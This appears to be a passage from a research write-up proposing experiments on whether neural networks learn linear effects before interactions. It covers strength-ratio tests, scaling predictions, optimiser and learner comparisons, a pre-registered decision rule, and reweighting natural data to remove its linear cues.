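Biderman and colleagues raise the concern that natural data may simply favour low-order patterns, which would be a problem even with perfect measurements. They also report that early predictions from OpenFold, a model that predicts protein structures, were close to the best flattened versions of its final ones, as if it had learned the spatial dimensions one after another. A learner that picks up the directions of largest variance first would show the same sequence. If networks learn linear effects first in natural data but show no such preference in a matched planted task, the data are more likely to be the cause of that order.

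Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how sample size can determine which features a network uses. They treat a network as if it compressed its training labels as far as possible. For N examples, the cost of a solution in bits is

(cost of describing the model) + N · (average cost of each label, given the model)

A simple rule has a low model cost and an accurate rule has a low cost per label. The cheapest solution therefore changes from the simple rule to the accurate one at

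N = (difference in model cost) / (difference in cost per label)

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark that helped to predict the label. For each feature, they shuffled all the others, trained networks on samples of increasing size, and added up the excess loss on new examples before the network had learned the feature. From these totals they predicted the sample size at which a network trained on the unshuffled images would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

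This is good evidence that a preference for a simple feature can come from a small sample. But the theory doesn't explain why a feature is hard to learn, because it measures difficulty by the number of examples a network needs to learn the feature. It also compares fully trained networks at different sample sizes, not checkpoints from one run.

We can estimate how much of the delay in learning interactions comes from having more pairs than single inputs to choose from. Suppose one of 100 inputs matches the label 90% of the time and the product of some pair always matches it. Naming one input takes 6.6 bits and naming a pair takes 12.3. Each label then takes another 0.47 bits given the single input, and none given the pair. An ideal compressor that only had to name the inputs would therefore make up the extra 5.6 bits and switch to the pair after about 12 examples (5.6/0.47). Networks need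 far more than that, so most of their delay must come from how they search.

### The strength-ratio test

The following protocol is a proposal. The target is

y = a·x1 + b·x2·x3

with d balanced, independent inputs of equal variance and a² + b² = 1. The strength ratio R = b²/a² compares the interaction with the linear effect. The experimenter trains networks at R = ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, measures both half-times at each value, and finds the ratio at which they coincide.

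If this break-even ratio is 1, the network has no bias towards linear effects. If it is 4, the interaction has to account for four times as much variance as the linear effect to be learned equally fast. A value below 1 indicates a bias towards the interaction. This interpretation assumes that making an effect stronger shortens its half-time, which isn't true of every optimiser. Under spectral descent, for example, strong modes take longer to reach half their final size. The experimenter should therefore plot the ratio of the two half-times against R and check which way the curve slopes. Whatever the slope, the half-time ratio at R = 1 shows which effect was learned first at equal strength.

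Hermann and Lampinen ran the closest published precedent, an experiment with an XOR-type feature and a linear one, and found a break-even ratio for reliance above 1.8. But both features predicted the same label, so learning one reduced the need for the other, and they didn't measure half-times. The terms of the proposed target are uncorrelated, so under squared loss, fitting one doesn't reduce the error left for the other.

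### How the ratio should change with the number of inputs

In the kernel regime, an effect's half-time doesn't depend on its strength. An ordinary ReLU network in this regime therefore learns the linear effect first at every strength ratio R, and the interaction's half-time is roughly d times as long.

For networks that learn features, the head start that LaBonte and Muthukumar found suggests a rough formula. With starting sizes of about θ for the linear effect and θ/√d for the interaction, and exponential growth at rates proportional to a and b, the half-times are about ln(1/θ)/a and ln(√d/θ)/b. They coincide when

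b/a = 1 + ln(d) / (2·ln(1/θ))

and the break-even strength ratio is the square of this. The table uses θ = 0.01:

| Inputs | Kernel regime: interaction half-time ÷ linear half-time, at any R | Feature learning: the same quotient at R = 1 | Feature learning: break-even strength ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 105 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 314 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

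The last two columns are rough estimates. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a classification loss, and in a ReLU network the growth rates are closer to 0.5a and 0.4b, which would raise the break-even ratios by about half. But the test doesn't need exact constants, because the two theories predict very different trends. As the number of inputs rises from 30 to 1,000, the quotient of half-times at equal strength should grow more than thirtyfold in the kernel regime and by less than a third in the feature-learning regime.

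Glasgow found that a ReLU network can learn an isolated XOR from far fewer examples than a kernel method needs, which is consistent with the slower trend.

Varying the size of the starting weights provides another test. Suppose every weight, including the output weights, starts at ε in a network with a smooth activation such as SiLU. The weights behind the linear effect grow at a rate proportional to their size, and those behind the interaction at a rate proportional to the square of their size. If the two effects are equally strong and separate networks learn them, the interaction takes about 1/(ε·ln(1/ε)) times as long as the linear effect, which is 4 times at ε = 0.1 and 22 times at ε = 0.01. In the ReLU formula with 100 inputs, this ratio instead falls from 2 to 1.5 when θ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. Smaller starting weights should therefore increase the ratio in SiLU networks and slightly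 reduce it in ReLU networks.

### Runs with one effect, and runs with the product supplied

Comparing the combined run with one network trained on a·x1 alone and another trained on b·x2·x3 alone, with the same coefficients as before, shows whether the effects influence each other. The terms don't compete through the loss, but they share hidden units. A ReLU unit learns the interaction only to the extent that x2 and x3 can affect whether it is on. Once its weight on x1 is much larger than all its other weights, x1 alone determines whether it is on, and the unit can learn almost nothing of the interaction. This would make the interaction's half-time longer in the combined run than in the run on b·x2·x3 alone. The half-time could also be shorter, because learning x1 increases the output weights, and units with larger output weights learn faster.

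The number of units matters for the same reason. LaBonte and Muthukumar used only 10 units in several of their simulations, and all 10 could end up fitting x1. A few hundred would be safer. Glasgow's proof requires only a small fraction of the units to learn the interaction, because the output weights of those units then grow and increase their effect on the network's output.

Another set of runs gives the network the product x2·x3 as an extra input, so the target is a weighted sum of two inputs and the network doesn't have to discover which ones to multiply. At R = 1, both effects should have the same half-time. If the network still learns x1 first, the measurement or the setup is faulty. At other values of R, these runs show how strength alone changes the half-times under a given optimiser. The difference between these half-times and those from the main runs at the same R is the delay caused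 by having to construct the product. This difference is a cleaner measure than the break-even ratio when the optimiser takes longer to learn strong effects.

A further check is to give each effect its own output, as Lampinen and colleagues did. They also found that, before training began, a linear model could read their single-input feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. A probe of that layer would therefore show the linear effect as already learned at step zero, so half-times should be measured from the network's output.

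### Optimisers, learning rates and learners that are not networks

The experimenter should repeat the main runs with SGD, Adam and Muon, each at three learning rates and three initialization scales. A single shared learning rate wouldn't give a fair comparison of the optimizers.

Theory also gives a reason to vary the learning rate within one optimiser. The original results on the information exponent assumed very small steps. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound to ordinary SGD, so the number of examples needed should still grow with the same power of d for linear and quadratic effects. The settings matter more when SGD reuses batches. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), SGD can then learn any polynomial of one weighted sum from about d examples, up to logarithms, but it loses this advantage with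 the wrong settings.

Researchers can check whether a run is in the kernel regime by measuring, before training, how well each effect aligns with the network's tangent kernel. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses this alignment to measure how easy a feature is to learn. If the alignment accurately predicts the half-times at every R, the network is probably behaving like a kernel method, but if the half-times change with R, the network is not behaving like one.

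Learners other than neural networks show how much of the order is specific to networks:

- Linear regression on all 100 inputs and all 4,950 products, trained by gradient descent from zero on unlimited data, learns both effects at the same rate at every R. Any other result indicates a fault in the measurement.
- A search that tests every candidate's correlation should break even at R = 1.85 with 100 inputs, counting examples instead of training steps.
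- Kernel regression has a fixed order that doesn't depend on R.
- Boosted decision trees should learn x1 first at almost any R if they have enough data. A tree chooses one input at a time, and neither x2 nor x3 reduces the error on its own, so the trees find the product only after splitting on one of them by chance.

The search is the most useful comparison because it examines every candidate and has no preference for simple ones. A network that breaks even at R = 2 with 100 inputs is biased towards linear effects, but hardly more than the search is. If it breaks even at R = 20, the number of candidates explains very little of its bias.

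### Checkpoints, seeds and the decision rule

The main setting can start from the simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar, with 100 inputs, fresh batches of 5,000, a learning rate of 0.05 and θ = 0.01, but with 256 units. Measurements should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example one each time the step count grows by 5%. This takes about 190 measurements between steps 10 and 100,000, and interpolation then gives half-times to within a few per cent. Each measurement produces only two coefficients, so there is no need to save the weights. If the linear half-time is below 50 steps, the learning rate is too high to time the effects accurately.

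With 10,000 test inputs, the standard error of each coefficient is at most about 0.01. At R = 64 the linear coefficient is 0.12, so its halfway mark, 0.06, is still about six standard errors from zero.

The number of seeds determines how small a bias the test can detect. Suppose the natural logarithm of the half-time quotient has a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds. With five seeds, the 95% interval around a quotient of 1.5 runs from about 1.03 to 2.2, which barely excludes 1. With 20 seeds, it runs from 1.3 to 1.7. Each seed should fix the starting weights and the stream of inputs, and the experimenter should use the same 20 seeds at every R. Resampling whole seeds and recalculating the crossing point each time gives an interval for the break-even ratio.

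Some runs may never learn one of the effects. Dropping them would make the network seem to learn that effect faster than it does, so the experimenter should record its half-time as later than the last step and compare medians. If more than half the runs at some R never learn the effect, the median is known only to be later than the last step.

With nine strength ratios and 27 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and starting scale, some setting will probably support either answer by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose one main setting and write down the decision rule before training, for example:

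- If the 95% interval for the quotient at R = 1 lies entirely above 1.1, the linear effect came first and the result supports the weak claim.
- If the interval lies entirely below 0.9, the interaction came first and the result contradicts both claims.
- If it lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the effects tied, which also counts against both claims.
- Any other interval is undecided and calls for 20 more seeds, once.
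- The strong claim also fails if the interaction came first at any other R, using a 99.5% interval to allow for the nine comparisons.

If the linear effect comes first at every ratio up to 64, the strong claim stands only over that range. The undecided category matters because early null results can be wrong. For example, Biderman and colleagues describe the hypothesis that models are more likely to memorise data they see late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods found one.

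### Natural data with the linear effects removed

Natural data have no strength ratio to adjust, but a researcher can remove the information a linear model could use. For a task with two classes, the researcher weights the examples so that every input has the same weighted mean in both classes. The label then has zero covariance with every input, so the best linear predictor under squared loss is a constant. If many sets of weights achieve this, the researcher should choose the most even one. Unlike the shuffling used by Marty and colleagues, this method doesn't require a list of the features in advance.

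Applying such weights to the test images isolates the non-linear part of a network. Any linear logit has zero covariance with the label on the weighted test set, so whatever covariance the network's logit has must come from non-linear effects. Accuracy lacks this property, because a linear classifier can score above 50% even when its covariance with the label is zero. The researcher can track the covariance across checkpoints for a network trained on the original data and another trained on the weighted data:

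- If the non-linear part appears sooner in the weighted run, learning the linear effects was delaying it, as the linear cues did in the planted tasks.
- If it appears later, the linear effects were helping, as in a staircase.
- If the timing is the same, the non-linear part is slow to learn for other reasons, such as weak effects or a difficult search.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size. If a single binary cue matches the label in 90% of examples, the other 10% must carry half the total weight, and 10,000 examples then have an effective sample size of about 3,600. At 99% agreement, it falls to about 400. This reduction could slow learning, so the experiment needs a control run with the same weights shuffled among examples of the same class. The control has the same effective sample size but keeps most of the linear effects.

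Weighting also amplifies labelling errors, because a mislabelled image usually looks like an exception to the linear rule. If 1% of labels are wrong in the example with 90% agreement, the errors make up about 4% of the weighted data. No suitable weights exist if a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. This is likely when there are fewer than about two examples per input value, so 5,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each would be too few. Reducing the images to a few hundred principal components before training would solve this, although the result would apply only to the reduced images.

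The non-linear part still includes curved main effects. Researchers can remove most of these by dividing each input into ten ranges and weighting the examples so that each range is equally common in both classes. With 192 inputs, this requires 1,728 constraints instead of 192, so the weights become less even and the effective sample shrinks further. The remaining effects are mostly interactions, but their number and individual strengths are unknown. Weighting may also have changed their strength, since it alters the covariances and higher-order statistics of each class. The experiment can therefore show whether linear effects delay or help the learning of interactions in a particular dataset, but it can't test the weak claim, which requires effects of equal strength.
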